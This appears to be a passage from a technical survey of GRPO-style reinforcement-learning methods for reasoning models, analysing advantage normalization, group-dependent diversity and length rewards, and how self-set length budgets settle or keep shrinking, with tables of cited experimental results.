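Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed removing the division for a different reason. It gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always passes or almost always fails, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. Their method without the division is called Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for large groups, training without the division maximizes the average of p, the policy's pass rate on a prompt, while GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p. A small gain in p therefore counts 1/√(p(1 − p))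 times as much under GRPO, which is 2 at a pass rate of 50%, 4.6 at 5% and 10 at 1%. With a reliable right-or-wrong reward, both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt, so the division mainly changes which prompts training prioritizes.

Dr. GRPO also removes a division by response length, which had weakened the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO produced shorter wrong answers, but they removed both divisions at once. Wang and Yu removed only the division by the standard deviation, so their experiments are better evidence on side terms.

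Without division by the group's spread, advantages get smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the reduction at nearly threefold for a group of 8 with one correct answer, and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128. A higher learning rate can make up for the average reduction, but not for differences in the reduction between prompts.

That variation may be useful. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a prompt's rewards vary little, its gradient also changes slowly as the parameters move, so the update can safely take a larger step. The proof assumes a simplified model with one correct answer per prompt. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, dividing by the spread scored about 3 points higher than subtracting the mean alone on easy problems and 7 points higher on hard ones after 300 steps, but the gap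 then narrowed. On a problem set that a 7-billion-parameter model had already largely solved, the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, found that removing the division helped when rewards were highly concentrated, as on easy data, and made little difference when they stayed spread out.

Removing the division can also make a wanted side reward too weak to learn from. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness score between −3 and 3 and one point for correct format. Ordinary GRPO reached 76.3% correct format, while GRPO without the division reached 0%, averaged over five runs. This is possibly because the division had been enlarging the format signal in groups with similar correctness scores. A designer who removes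 it may therefore need to raise the weights of the side rewards that matter.

### Normalizing each reward separately

GDPO normalizes correctness and the side score separately, each with its own mean and standard deviation, and then adds the results:

A_i = w_c · A_i(correctness) + w_s · A_i(side).

The weights are now applied after the division, so they don't cancel. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch without changing their relative sizes on different prompts. GDPO also preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. If one of two responses in a group earns neither of two available points, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one point or both, while GDPO gives it twice as large an advantage for earning both as for earning one.

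On tool calling, GDPO raised the share of correctly formatted outputs to 80.7% and average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%. Another test rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, GDPO reached 29.4% accuracy against GRPO's 23.1%, and fewer of its answers exceeded the limit. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO's accuracy advantage came mostly from avoiding a drop.

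Separate normalization does not remove the incentive to give short wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, the side score still gets a normalized advantage, now multiplied by its weight, and tiny differences in that score count as much as large ones. This may be why Wang's separately normalized agents avoided collapse but did worse than the baseline, even though their side reward had a weight of only 0.1. Smaller weights also did not reliably restore the intended priorities. When Liu, Dong and colleagues cut the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 on a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 points. The model still learned to stay short first because that was much easier than being correct.

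### Dropping groups with no difference in correctness

Yu's results support this remedy, as long as the filter checks correctness itself. In the remaining groups, which contain both right and wrong answers, the side term keeps roughly its intended influence. Raising the length weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered final accuracy only from 76.4% to 73.6%. With about 15% of the checker's verdicts flipped at random, accuracy still ended at 75.6% after correction for the flips.

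Filtering on correctness takes more computation and discards data. In Yu's DAPO comparison, it required 69 batches of generated answers instead of 40. The filter also drops all-correct groups, where a brevity reward could do the most good with the least risk. In Wang's experiment, it discarded between 23% and 77% of samples at each step.

Hard prompts lose the most updates to the filter. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that, in groups of eight, the hardest prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per training run, against 5.26 for easy ones. A plain right-or-wrong reward would give no update from the dropped groups either, so the filter misses a chance to learn from these prompts more than it removes an existing signal. *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tries to learn from some failed prompts by sampling them again, for example 20 more times with greater randomness.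 It keeps only the correct answers and discards over 95% of the extra samples.

Filtering also needs a clear line between success and failure. On tasks with graded scores, such as WebShop, few groups are exactly tied, so the designer has to decide how small a difference to treat as a tie.

### Giving side rewards only to correct answers

If wrong answers get no side reward, a group with only wrong answers has equal rewards and produces no update. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared such designs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with groups of 16. A length penalty on both right and wrong answers cut the model's tokens per answer from 5,553 to 561 and its accuracy on MATH-500 from 88.8% to 68.0%.

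All eight of the paper's runs with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, including one with a weight of 0.01. The runs that varied this weight are hard to interpret because their printed formula favors *longer* wrong answers, while the paper's explanation assumes a penalty on length. The penalty on all answers doesn't have this ambiguity.

Restricting the reward to correct answers did not always prevent collapse. One run ended at 84.4% accuracy and 2,255 tokens, but a second with the same reward fell to 59.6% and 591 tokens. Lee and colleagues attribute such collapses to advantages that grow without limit as answer lengths converge. That can't be right as stated, because no normalized advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.87. A simpler explanation is that the cancellation keeps the pressure to be shorter at full strength in an all-correct group, however small the remaining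 differences in length.

The paper's own method, ACOER, adds a moving length budget and lowers the weight of the brevity bonus when accuracy drops. It kept accuracy at 88.4% with 2,134 tokens in the one run reported. By the same algebra, lowering the weight can help only in groups with some wrong answers, because the weight cancels when all 16 answers are correct.

Restricting the length bonus to correct answers also leads to more long answers. When Liu, Dong and colleagues did this, their 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. The share of answers over 4,000 tokens also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO.

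## Who is credited when a response moves the threshold for the others?

When a reward depends on the whole group, one response can raise or lower the rewards of the others. GRPO favors responses that lower them. That defeats rewards for diversity, but it also discourages a policy from loosening a length budget that its own answers set.

### Own value and externality

Gao and colleagues consider any reward that depends on a response and on the rest of its group, in whatever order the others come. Each response y then has two expected values:

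own(y) = E[r_1 | y_1 = y]

ext(y) = E[r_2 + … + r_K | y_1 = y]

The first is the reward y can expect for itself. The second, ext(y), is the total reward its groupmates can expect when y is in the group. The externality is the difference in this total between one y and another. If each response's reward depends only on that response, ext(y) is the same for every y and drops out of the update.

The theorem says that the expected update is proportional to

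E[(own(y) + α · ext(y)) ∇log π(y | x)],

where only α depends on the estimator: it is +1 for the true gradient of the group's average reward, 0 with no group baseline and −1/(K − 1) under GRPO's mean subtraction.

The group's total reward depends on all K responses, so its true gradient multiplies ∇log π(y_1 | x) by the whole total, r_1 + … + r_K. Averaged over the other responses, that total is own(y_1) + ext(y_1). An update with no group baseline multiplies this term by r_1 alone, which averages to own(y_1). GRPO multiplies it by r_1 minus the mean reward of the others, up to a constant factor, and this averages to own(y_1) − ext(y_1)/(K − 1). The usual argument that a baseline cancels doesn't apply here, because it requires the baseline not to depend on y_1, and the others' rewards do.

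The identity covers mean subtraction only. Dividing by the group's standard deviation adds a further distortion that has no simple formula.

### Why this is a tournament

An update with weight α pushes the policy in the same direction as a game in which each of K players maximizes its own reward plus α times the total reward of the others. At α = +1, all players share one payoff, as a team would. At α = 0, each player maximizes only its own reward. Under GRPO, a player's payoff is its reward minus the average reward of the others, so lowering that average by 0.1 increases the payoff as much as raising the player's own reward by 0.1. These payoffs always sum to zero.

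Each response is generated without access to the others in its group, so none lowers another's reward on purpose. But training makes the kinds of response that tend to lower the others' rewards more probable, and the same policy generates every response in the group.

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied this kind of incentive in the workplace. They modeled two workers whose output is the sum of their investment in skill and luck. The worker with the higher output gets a prize W_1 and the other gets W_2, whatever the margin. Each worker invests until the cost of a little more skill equals the gap W_1 − W_2 times the resulting increase in the chance of winning. When firms compete for workers who don't mind risk, they set the gap so that workers invest as much as they would if paid for each unit of output. A prize for beating a fixed standard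 can produce the same investment.

Comparing two workers also removes the noise they share. If a supervisor's bias affects both equally, it does not change who wins, much as subtracting a group mean removes the effect of the prompt's difficulty.

In that model, a worker's investment affects only that worker's output. This corresponds to an ordinary reward, for which subtracting the group mean is harmless. The incentives change when contestants can hurt each other. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that firms that pay by comparison should narrow pay gaps to reduce uncooperative behavior. *Sabotage in Tournaments* found in a laboratory experiment that a larger gap between prizes increased both effort and sabotage. The analogy with GRPO is loose in one respect, because GRPO's advantages depend on the margin as well as the rank.

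### What the tournament does to a diversity bonus

Suppose a group has two answers, each of quality 0.8, and the reward is quality × (1 + 2d), where d is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, and two copies of one answer earn 0.8 each. In both cases each answer's reward equals its group's mean, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero and the policy gets no signal that variety tripled the reward.

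GRPO keeps part of a bonus like this when groups are larger. For a bonus based on symmetric comparisons between pairs, it keeps (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of the weight that the true gradient would give the bonus, where K is the group size. The fraction is zero at K = 2, a third at K = 4 and three sevenths at K = 8, and it never reaches a half. If every member of a group receives the same reward, such as the best score in the group, GRPO keeps none of it at any group size.

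Gao and colleagues first tested the theory on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, in a task where they could read its probabilities exactly. The model chose one of four lettered options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and earned a bonus equal to the share of its groupmates that chose differently. Theory gives the probabilities at which each update should stop changing the policy:

| Update | Predicted probabilities | After 500 steps |
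|---|---|---|
| GRPO, K = 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| GRPO, K = 4 | 0.875, 0.125, 0, 0 | 0.878, 0.122, 0, 0 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 0.792, 0.208, 0, 0 | 0.797, 0.203, 0, 0 |
| No group baseline, K = 2 | 0.750, 0.250, 0, 0 | 0.758, 0.242, 0, 0 |
| True gradient, K = 2 | 0.537, 0.287, 0.138, 0.037 | 0.541, 0.285, 0.136, 0.038 |

In each of the 12 runs with an exact prediction, the differences from that prediction totaled at most 0.018 across the four options. At K = 2, GRPO put all the probability on the best option even when the bonus had five times this weight.

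The second test used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers over many samples would match the country's. The reward for answer y was 2t(y) minus the share of groupmates that gave the same answer, where t(y) is the share of people who gave y in the survey. On average, this reward is highest when the policy's distribution equals t.

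With two samples, the deduction for agreeing is the same for both and cancels, so the more popular answer always wins. After 200 steps with K = 2, the squared error on unseen questions was 0.491 under GRPO, compared with 0.197 for the untrained model, 0.131 without a group baseline, and 0.081 with Team-GRPO, the correction that Gao and colleagues propose. On about 97% of test items, at least 90% of the GRPO model's samples agreed. Increasing the group size to eight reduced GRPO's error only to 0.179.

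The third test was open-ended writing on NoveltyBench, which draws ten samples per prompt and scores the set for quality and novelty together. The training reward multiplied quality by a bonus for distance from the groupmates. These are averages over three runs with K = 2:

| Model | Set utility | Distinct answers in ten | Quality of first sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
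| GRPO | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |

When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. GRPO produced the best single answers, but a designer who wanted only those would have no reason to add a diversity bonus, and increasing the bonus made GRPO's training groups less diverse. The GRPO model had also moved further from the untrained model, but when Gao and colleagues compared checkpoints that had moved equally far, Team-GRPO still led by 0.84 in utility. With groups of eight, Team-GRPO's lead at equal training steps was smaller, 4.68 against 4.12.

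### Crediting a response for its effect on the group

Team-GRPO sets α to +1. Write R(G) for the total reward of group G, and R(G without y_i) for the total when the remaining K − 1 responses are scored as if they were the whole group. The advantage is

A_i = R(G) − K/(K − 1) · R(G without y_i),

which equals K times the change that y_i makes to the group's average reward. The subtracted part does not depend on y_i, so it cancels on average and the expected update follows the true gradient.

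For rewards built from pairwise distances, the recalculation requires no extra model calls, but a judge that scores the whole set has to make K additional judgments per group. With two samples, removing one leaves nothing to compare, so Gao and colleagues estimate the missing baseline from the other sample and the rest of the batch. In their exact calculations, the update had 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of GRPO's for groups of four or more.

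A simpler remedy is to increase the bonus. For a symmetric pairwise bonus, multiplying its coefficient by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2) makes GRPO's expected update match the true gradient. The factor is 3 at K = 4 and 7/3 at K = 8, and no factor works at K = 2. In the four-option task, tripling the bonus at K = 4 moved GRPO's option probabilities to 0.538, 0.286, 0.130 and 0.046, close to the true optimum.

Retuning the coefficient cannot exactly match the true gradient when the comparison is asymmetric, as when each response's own quality multiplies its distance from the others. In exact calculations with graded quality, this mattered less as the group size K grew. The best coefficient recovered an average of 11% of Team-GRPO's objective at K = 2, 89% at K = 4 and 96% at K = 8.

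There is also an exact estimator for α = 0. It recalculates the other responses' rewards as if the response being scored were not in the group, then compares that response's reward with their average. The response therefore doesn't influence its own baseline, and it gets no credit for its effect on the others' rewards.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training*, arrived at the same baseline for models that predict how a scene continues. Their reward adds a term for agreement with a recorded outcome and subtracts one for agreement with the rest of the group, so that training does not eliminate rare outcomes. In groups of eight, replacing their baseline with the group mean changed the distance between generated and simulated landing times only from 0.241 to 0.243.

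That is compatible with the large effects in the opinion experiment because the two rewards require different values of α. Li and Chen's reward produces the right frequencies at α = 0, so GRPO's α of −1/7 is a small error. The opinion reward requires α = +1, so even an update with no group baseline misses it.

Dividing by the standard deviation did far more damage in the video experiments, raising the distance to between 0.293 and 0.322. A reward with no comparison to the group gave 0.329. If a scene has only two possible outcomes, a group has only two reward values, and normalization preserves only which one is higher. In one example, six of eight videos match the record and receive +0.33, while the other two receive −1.00. Normalization changes these to +0.58 and −1.73, exactly what a plain match-or-mismatch reward would give.

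### A length penalty that sums to zero

Gao and colleagues ran their experiments on diversity and matching a distribution. Their theorem also covers length rewards computed from the group, but its consequences for length are inferences they did not test.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, plus 0.001 for each token below the group's mean length or minus 0.001 for each token above it. Suppose also that all four answers in a group are correct, and training then halves their lengths.

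| Lengths | Mean length | Length terms | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 600, 800, 1,000 | 700 | +0.30, +0.10, −0.10, −0.30 | 1 |
| 200, 300, 400, 500 | 350 | +0.15, +0.05, −0.05, −0.15 | 1 |

The length terms sum to zero in any group, so shortening responses cannot raise the average reward. The rest of the group loses whatever one response gains, so the externality is the negative of that response's own length term. The update gives that term a weight of 1 − α, which is zero for the true gradient and K/(K − 1) for GRPO, or 4/3 in a group of four. GRPO therefore keeps pushing responses to be shorter, even though the objective it appears to maximize does not depend on length.

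GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it would compute the same advantages if the reward deducted 0.001 per token instead of measuring length against the group's mean. Measuring against the group changes only the reward curve, which stays flat while the answers shrink. The length term sets no point at which answers are short enough, so only a loss of correct answers can counteract the pressure to shorten them. Dividing by the standard deviation would also keep that pressure from weakening as the differences in length shrink.

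NVIDIA used a term of this kind for its open model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It scored the shortest response in each group of 16 as 1, the longest as 0, and the rest in proportion, then subtracted the group's average so that the adjustments would sum to zero. It did this separately for the reasoning and the final answer, each with a weight of 0.5. On the four lengths above, one such term gives +0.25, +0.08, −0.08 and −0.25. Halving all the lengths leaves these values unchanged, so the reward per token saved doubles.

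NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. The tournament reading predicts a drop, since the length term summed to zero within each group throughout. But NVIDIA also gave the shortest response a bonus if its quality score was near the top of its group, so the drop cannot be attributed to the zero-sum term alone.

Some length terms are not zero-sum, although they look it. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) tested one, adapted from an earlier method, that divides the difference between the mean length and a response's length by the response's length. For the four answers it gives +0.75, +0.17, −0.13 and −0.30, which add up to about 0.5, and halving every length leaves these values unchanged. The group's total reward therefore depends on how uneven the lengths are. Following the true gradient would encourage the policy to vary its lengths, which a designer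 of a brevity reward is unlikely to want.

Rewards for winning comparisons within a group also can't be used to measure overall progress when the total number of wins is fixed. *Tournament-GRPO*, which uses contests between responses as its reward, measures progress with separate evaluations and uses the training reward only to check that the scoring works normally.

These penalties work because of the tournament. Team-GRPO would remove the length pressure by giving every answer in the table the same advantage.

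### When one response sets the budget

The budget could instead be the length of the shortest correct answer, as in ShorterBetter, but with 0.001 deducted only for each token over it and wrong answers earning 0. The same four correct answers would then earn 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If the shortest had been 600 tokens instead of 400, it would still have earned 1.0, and the other three would each have gained 0.2.

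The longer answer's own value is unchanged, and its externality is +0.6. The true gradient includes the full externality, so it favors the longer answer by 0.6. An update at α = 0 gives the two answers equal credit. GRPO, with α = −1/3, gives the longer answer 0.2 less credit than the shorter one, which penalizes it for loosening the budget.

The estimators for the three values of α show where this matters. GRPO's advantages are multiplied here by 4/3 to put all three on the same scale.

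| Answer | Reward | GRPO | α = 0 | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | 1.0 | +0.40 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| 600 tokens | 0.8 | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| 800 tokens | 0.6 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

Team-GRPO treats only one answer differently, the one that sets the budget. It gives that answer the same negative advantage as the longest answer, because the other three would have averaged 0.8 instead of 0.6 without it.

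In larger groups, the true gradient can even favor mistakes. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are correct, the shortest has 400 tokens, and the next shortest has 600. The 400-token answer earns a reward of 1 but lowers the total reward of the other 15 by 3, so the group would have earned 2 more if that answer had been wrong. GRPO, however, treats the correct version as better by 1.2.

Gao and colleagues argue that a designer may want α = +1 or α = 0, but would never want to credit a response for lowering the rewards of others. Their argument holds for diversity, where a change in the others' rewards reflects something of value. It is weaker for a budget. Loosening the budget raises the other answers' scores even though the answers are unchanged, so α = +1 rewards the policy for loosening its own budget. The natural choice is α = 0, which treats the budget as given. GRPO is stricter than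 that, and gives the 400-token answer twice the advantage partly because it makes the others long by comparison.

The sign is the same for other budgets if two conditions hold. First, the budget must never fall when an answer gets longer, which is true of the shortest length, the median, the mean and any percentile. Second, the penalty must apply only to answers over the budget. If answers also lose reward for being too short, raising the budget helps some groupmates and hurts others, and the net effect can be positive or negative.

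A threshold set by the longest answer creates the same incentive. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives each correct response a length reward of 1 minus its length divided by that of the longest correct response in the group. The four answers would get 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. If the longest grew from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, it would still get 0, but the others would rise to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. On the scale of the last table, GRPO gives the original 1,000-token answer −0.40 and Team-GRPO gives it +0.20. The paper subtracts the group mean "to obtain an unbiased gradient", but for this reward the gradient is biased, and that bias keeps training from favoring the longest answer.

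### Keeping length out of the comparison

A length term can also change the advantage of a response without changing that response's own reward. In a group of 16 with one wrong answer, the mean reward for correctness is 0.9375, so a correct answer is only 0.0625 above the mean. With the zero-sum penalty of 0.001 per token, a correct answer that exceeds the mean length by more than 62.5 tokens gets a negative advantage. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes this problem and sets its penalty strength so that a top-scoring response of average length would not normally get a negative advantage.

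Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often that method reverses the sign of an advantage. On stored groups of responses with finely graded quality scores, it reversed 11.73% of advantages, compared with 0.30% when they reduced the same scores to two values. A length term can easily outweigh small differences in quality. A reversal alone does not show that the update is biased, because shifts in the group mean can cancel over many groups if each length term depends only on its own response.

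Their alternative, QGLAS, computes advantages from quality alone, then gives a bonus to positive-advantage responses that are shorter than the average length of such responses. QGLAS does not subtract the group's mean bonus afterward, so a response gets neither credit nor blame for moving the average length. In the theorem's terms, the length bonus has α = 0.

Weng and colleagues compared the methods at settings that made responses about 30% shorter than training on quality alone did. On Qwen3-4B, QGLAS kept 102.0% of the quality gained in training, compared with 75.5% for the method that reversed signs and 74.9% for NVIDIA's. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 98.4%, 70.2% and 68.3%. Separating length from quality explains only part of QGLAS's advantage. QGLAS also weakens the bonus when the good responses differ clearly in quality. A version with a fixed bonus kept substantially less of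 the gain, although it never reversed a sign.

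## Do length budgets set by the model's own correct answers settle or keep shrinking?

Some length budgets settle and others keep shrinking, depending mainly on whether the reward penalizes answers below the budget as well as above it. If it penalizes only longer answers, a budget set at the median length of the policy's correct answers leaves about half of them over the limit. The reward then keeps favoring shorter answers, and the budget shrinks with them until accuracy drops, the budget hits a floor or a researcher stops the run. If the reward penalizes answers on both sides of the budget, lengths can level off, but the reward doesn't determine where.

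### Four budgets for the same answers

Suppose the policy gives four correct answers to a problem, with lengths of 1,200, 1,500, 1,800 and 3,900 tokens. ShorterBetter takes the shortest as its target. With the same penalty as in the earlier examples, a correct answer of length ℓ earns 1 − 0.001·|ℓ − 1,200|.

HMPO, the method of Zheng and colleagues, uses the median correct length b, here 1,650. A correct answer shorter than b earns

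min(1, cos(πℓ/2b) + λ),

where λ is normally 0.8, and every other answer earns 0. At that setting, any correct answer below about 87% of the median gets the full reward of 1. A correct answer at or above the median gets the same reward as a wrong one.

LEAD, the method of Wei and colleagues, uses the mean correct length L, here 2,100, and penalizes distance from it in either direction:

max(−1, 1 − |ℓ − L|/L).

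LEAD normalizes this length score separately from correctness and then adds the two advantages.

The fourth design comes from industry. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a shopper will search for next. There is no single right answer, so each output gets a quality score Q between 0 and 1. The budget B is a low percentile of the reasoning lengths of the group's acceptable outputs, and an acceptable output earns roughly

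Q · exp(−λC), with C = max(0, ℓ − B)/B.

Outputs shorter than B get no extra reward. In the table, B is the 25th percentile (1,425 tokens), and λ and Q are both 1. These values are only for illustration.

| Correct answer | Shortest (ShorterBetter) | Low percentile (RecGPT-Mobile-V2) | Median (HMPO) | Mean (LEAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 1,500 tokens | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
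| 1,800 tokens | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 3,900 tokens | −1.70 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.14 |

The 1,800-token answer gets the best score under LEAD and 0 under HMPO. If the group also contained six wrong answers, HMPO's normalized advantages would be +2.07 and +1.92 for the two shorter correct answers and −0.50 for every other answer, including the two longer correct ones. If a group has only one correct answer, as can happen on a hard problem, that answer is its own median, so by the printed formula it gets 0 and the group produces no update.

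The designers disagree about whether to penalize answers below the budget. Wei and colleagues do, because a very short correct answer often comes from a shortcut instead of reasoning. The RecGPT-Mobile team argues that rewarding answers for being close to an exact length would encourage the policy to fill the budget with repetition.

### Why the rewards don't fix an absolute length

If every length in a group is multiplied by the same factor, the median and the mean are too, so the ratios ℓ/b and |ℓ − L|/L and the rewards stay the same. Answers of 600, 750, 900 and 1,950 tokens would get exactly the HMPO and LEAD scores in the table. Scaling also leaves rewards under the RecGPT-Mobile-V2 formula unchanged. These results apply without the clamps that some designs add, such as LEAD's rule keeping the target between 1,000 tokens and the maximum response length.

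ShorterBetter deducts a fixed amount for each token between an answer's length and the group's target length, so halving the four lengths would raise their average reward from 0.10 to 0.55. But adding 1,000 tokens to every answer would leave the rewards unchanged. A group of correct answers that are all the same length earns the maximum reward, whether that length is 500 tokens or 5,000.

As with the zero-sum length penalty, updates can shorten answers even though scaling all the lengths equally doesn't change the average reward. In a more evenly spread group, with correct answers of 1,200, 1,500, 1,800 and 2,100 tokens, the median and the mean are both 1,650. LEAD's scores are 0.73, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.73, which favor neither shorter nor longer answers overall. HMPO's are 1.00, 0.94, 0 and 0, so its update favors the two shorter answers, and would do so at any scale.

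LEAD's target can also fall when a few answers are much longer than the rest. In the first group, the 3,900-token answer scores far below the others, so the update makes answers like it less likely and the mean drops. Once the lengths are spread evenly around the mean, this pressure disappears. If we ignore any change in accuracy, we should therefore expect a mean target to fall at first and then level off, while a median budget with no reward above it should keep falling.

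### A median budget that kept falling

Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 6,500 difficult math problems, with ten answers per group. Under the median budget, the average response during training shrank from about 16,000 tokens to about 4,000. Under a fixed budget of 12,000 tokens, 75% of the model's initial average, the average stopped falling near 14,000.

The fixed-budget run used λ = 1, which removes the cosine's effect and gives every correct answer under the budget a reward of 1. Shortening an answer that already fits therefore earns no extra reward. Problems whose correct answers all exceed 12,000 tokens produce no update either, which may be why the average stayed above the budget.

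With λ = 1, the median budget had cut token use on five benchmarks by 42.5% by step 16, while average accuracy fell from the untrained model's 82.8% to 81.2%. The fixed budget had cut token use by 12.4% at step 40, with an accuracy of 82.1%.

With the default λ of 0.8, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems was 85.2% before training and 84.6% at step 16. After step 20, accuracy fell sharply while answers kept getting shorter. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of essential reasoning steps, and they stop training early, usually between steps 16 and 20.

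The main result for this model, 46% fewer tokens with almost no change in average accuracy, therefore describes one moment in training, not a length where it settled. With the median, no one has to choose a budget in advance, but someone still has to choose when to stop training, and that choice determines the final length.

One stalled run doesn't show that fixed budgets compress poorly. In Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, a method called LASER gives correct answers a bonus of 0.5 if they stay within a fixed target. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had averaged 10,177 tokens gave these results on four math benchmarks:

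| Fixed target | Average length after training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 10,177 | 56.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 4,509 | 60.2% |
| 4,096 tokens | 3,636 | 58.7% |
| 2,048 tokens | 2,895 | 57.1% |

A fixed target can therefore shorten answers a great deal, and its value influences how short they become.

### A mean target that leveled off

Wei and colleagues tracked LEAD's target while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with responses capped at 4,000 tokens. The averages below cover problems with at least one correct answer, except in the last two columns, which cover all responses.

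| Training steps | Average target | Accuracy in training | Responses that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2,628 | 42.7% | 47.1% |
| 50–59 | 1,868 | 68.0% | 15.4% |
| 451–460 | 1,830 | 78.0% | 5.0% |

The target fell by 760 tokens in about 50 steps, then by only 38 over the next 400. This matches the prediction for a two-sided penalty, but two other features of the setup could produce the same pattern.

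LEAD changes the weight of the length score during training. The weight started at 0.5, dropped to about 0.08 by step 50 and stayed near 0.07. The length target stopped falling at about the time the length score lost most of its influence.

The other is the 4,000-token cap. A response that reaches it before giving an answer counts as wrong, so training on correctness alone already favors shorter responses. When Wei and colleagues removed the length score, the trained model averaged 3,141 tokens on the test benchmarks, compared with 3,714 for full LEAD. Accuracy was also lower, at 50.6% against 53.4%. In this setting, the length score apparently kept responses longer than the cap alone would have.

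Raising the cap to 8,000 tokens, with the other settings unchanged, produced a model whose answers averaged 5,620 tokens, about 50% longer than with the lower cap. This would be expected if the reward formula doesn't favor a particular length and the cap helps determine how long answers are.

The target can also fall without any solution becoming shorter. If the policy stops finding the 3,900-token solution in the first example, the mean of the remaining correct answers drops from 2,100 to 1,500 tokens, although none of them has changed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such selection may have contributed to the fall. They also note that the target can settle above the length a problem needs, because it depends only on what the policy already writes.

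### Shortest, median or mean

Wei and colleagues also compared four ways of setting the target, keeping the two-sided penalty. These are averages over five math benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Target | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.9% | 9,213 |
| Shortest correct answer | 50.0% | 2,611 |
| Median correct answer | 50.1% | 2,990 |
| Mean of all answers | 51.5% | 3,230 |
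| Mean of correct answers | 53.4% | 3,714 |

Wei and colleagues blame the minimum's sensitivity to a single short answer. During training, correct answers earned an average length score of about 0.78 when the target was the minimum, compared with 0.85 for the other three targets.

But accuracy rises in the same order as length, so the mean may have done better only because it allowed longer answers. When Wei and colleagues repeated the LEAD run with the training data in different orders, accuracy ranged from 51.9% to 53.6%. The advantage of more than three points over the minimum and median is therefore more convincing than the two-point advantage over the mean of all answers. The median result is also weak evidence about HMPO, which doesn't penalize short correct answers.

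They also retrained the same model with the complete ShorterBetter method. It reached 46.7% accuracy with 3,664 tokens under the 4,000-token cap, and 44.6% with 2,713 tokens under the 8,000-token cap. Its answers became shorter when the cap was raised, whereas with LEAD they became longer. At 7 billion parameters, ShorterBetter lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 60.5%, and LEAD lowered it to 65.2%.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, offer some independent support for a target near the mean. They sampled answers from untrained Qwen3 models and compared each answer's length with the mean length of correct answers to the same question. On questions a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near or slightly below that mean and declined on both sides. Length made little difference on questions the model almost always or almost never solved.

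This is a correlation, and a mistake in the reasoning can make an answer both long and wrong. The same researchers found that training Qwen3-1.7B to write less raised its accuracy on many questions that it had solved 25% to 50% of the time. A policy therefore doesn't need to keep its answers as long as its correct ones were, on average, before training.

### Slowing or stopping the fall

*Think Right* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that simply favoring shorter answers drastically reduced both length and accuracy. It therefore gives correct answers a soft bonus around a median length. The bonus is 0.5 at the median and 0.27 at 10% above it, so answers slightly over the median keep part of it, whereas under HMPO they lose everything. The length reward is the larger of this bonus and a score that falls steadily from the shortest answer to the longest.

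Singh and colleagues compute the median length from the last ten training steps, separately for easy, medium and hard problems. This makes the median less noisy and slower to fall as answers get shorter, but it still falls once the older answers leave the window. Their method raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 39.8% to 48.2% and cut its answer length from 7,600 to 4,800 tokens. They also trained the model on answers from which they had removed less important steps, so the budget may not have caused these improvements.

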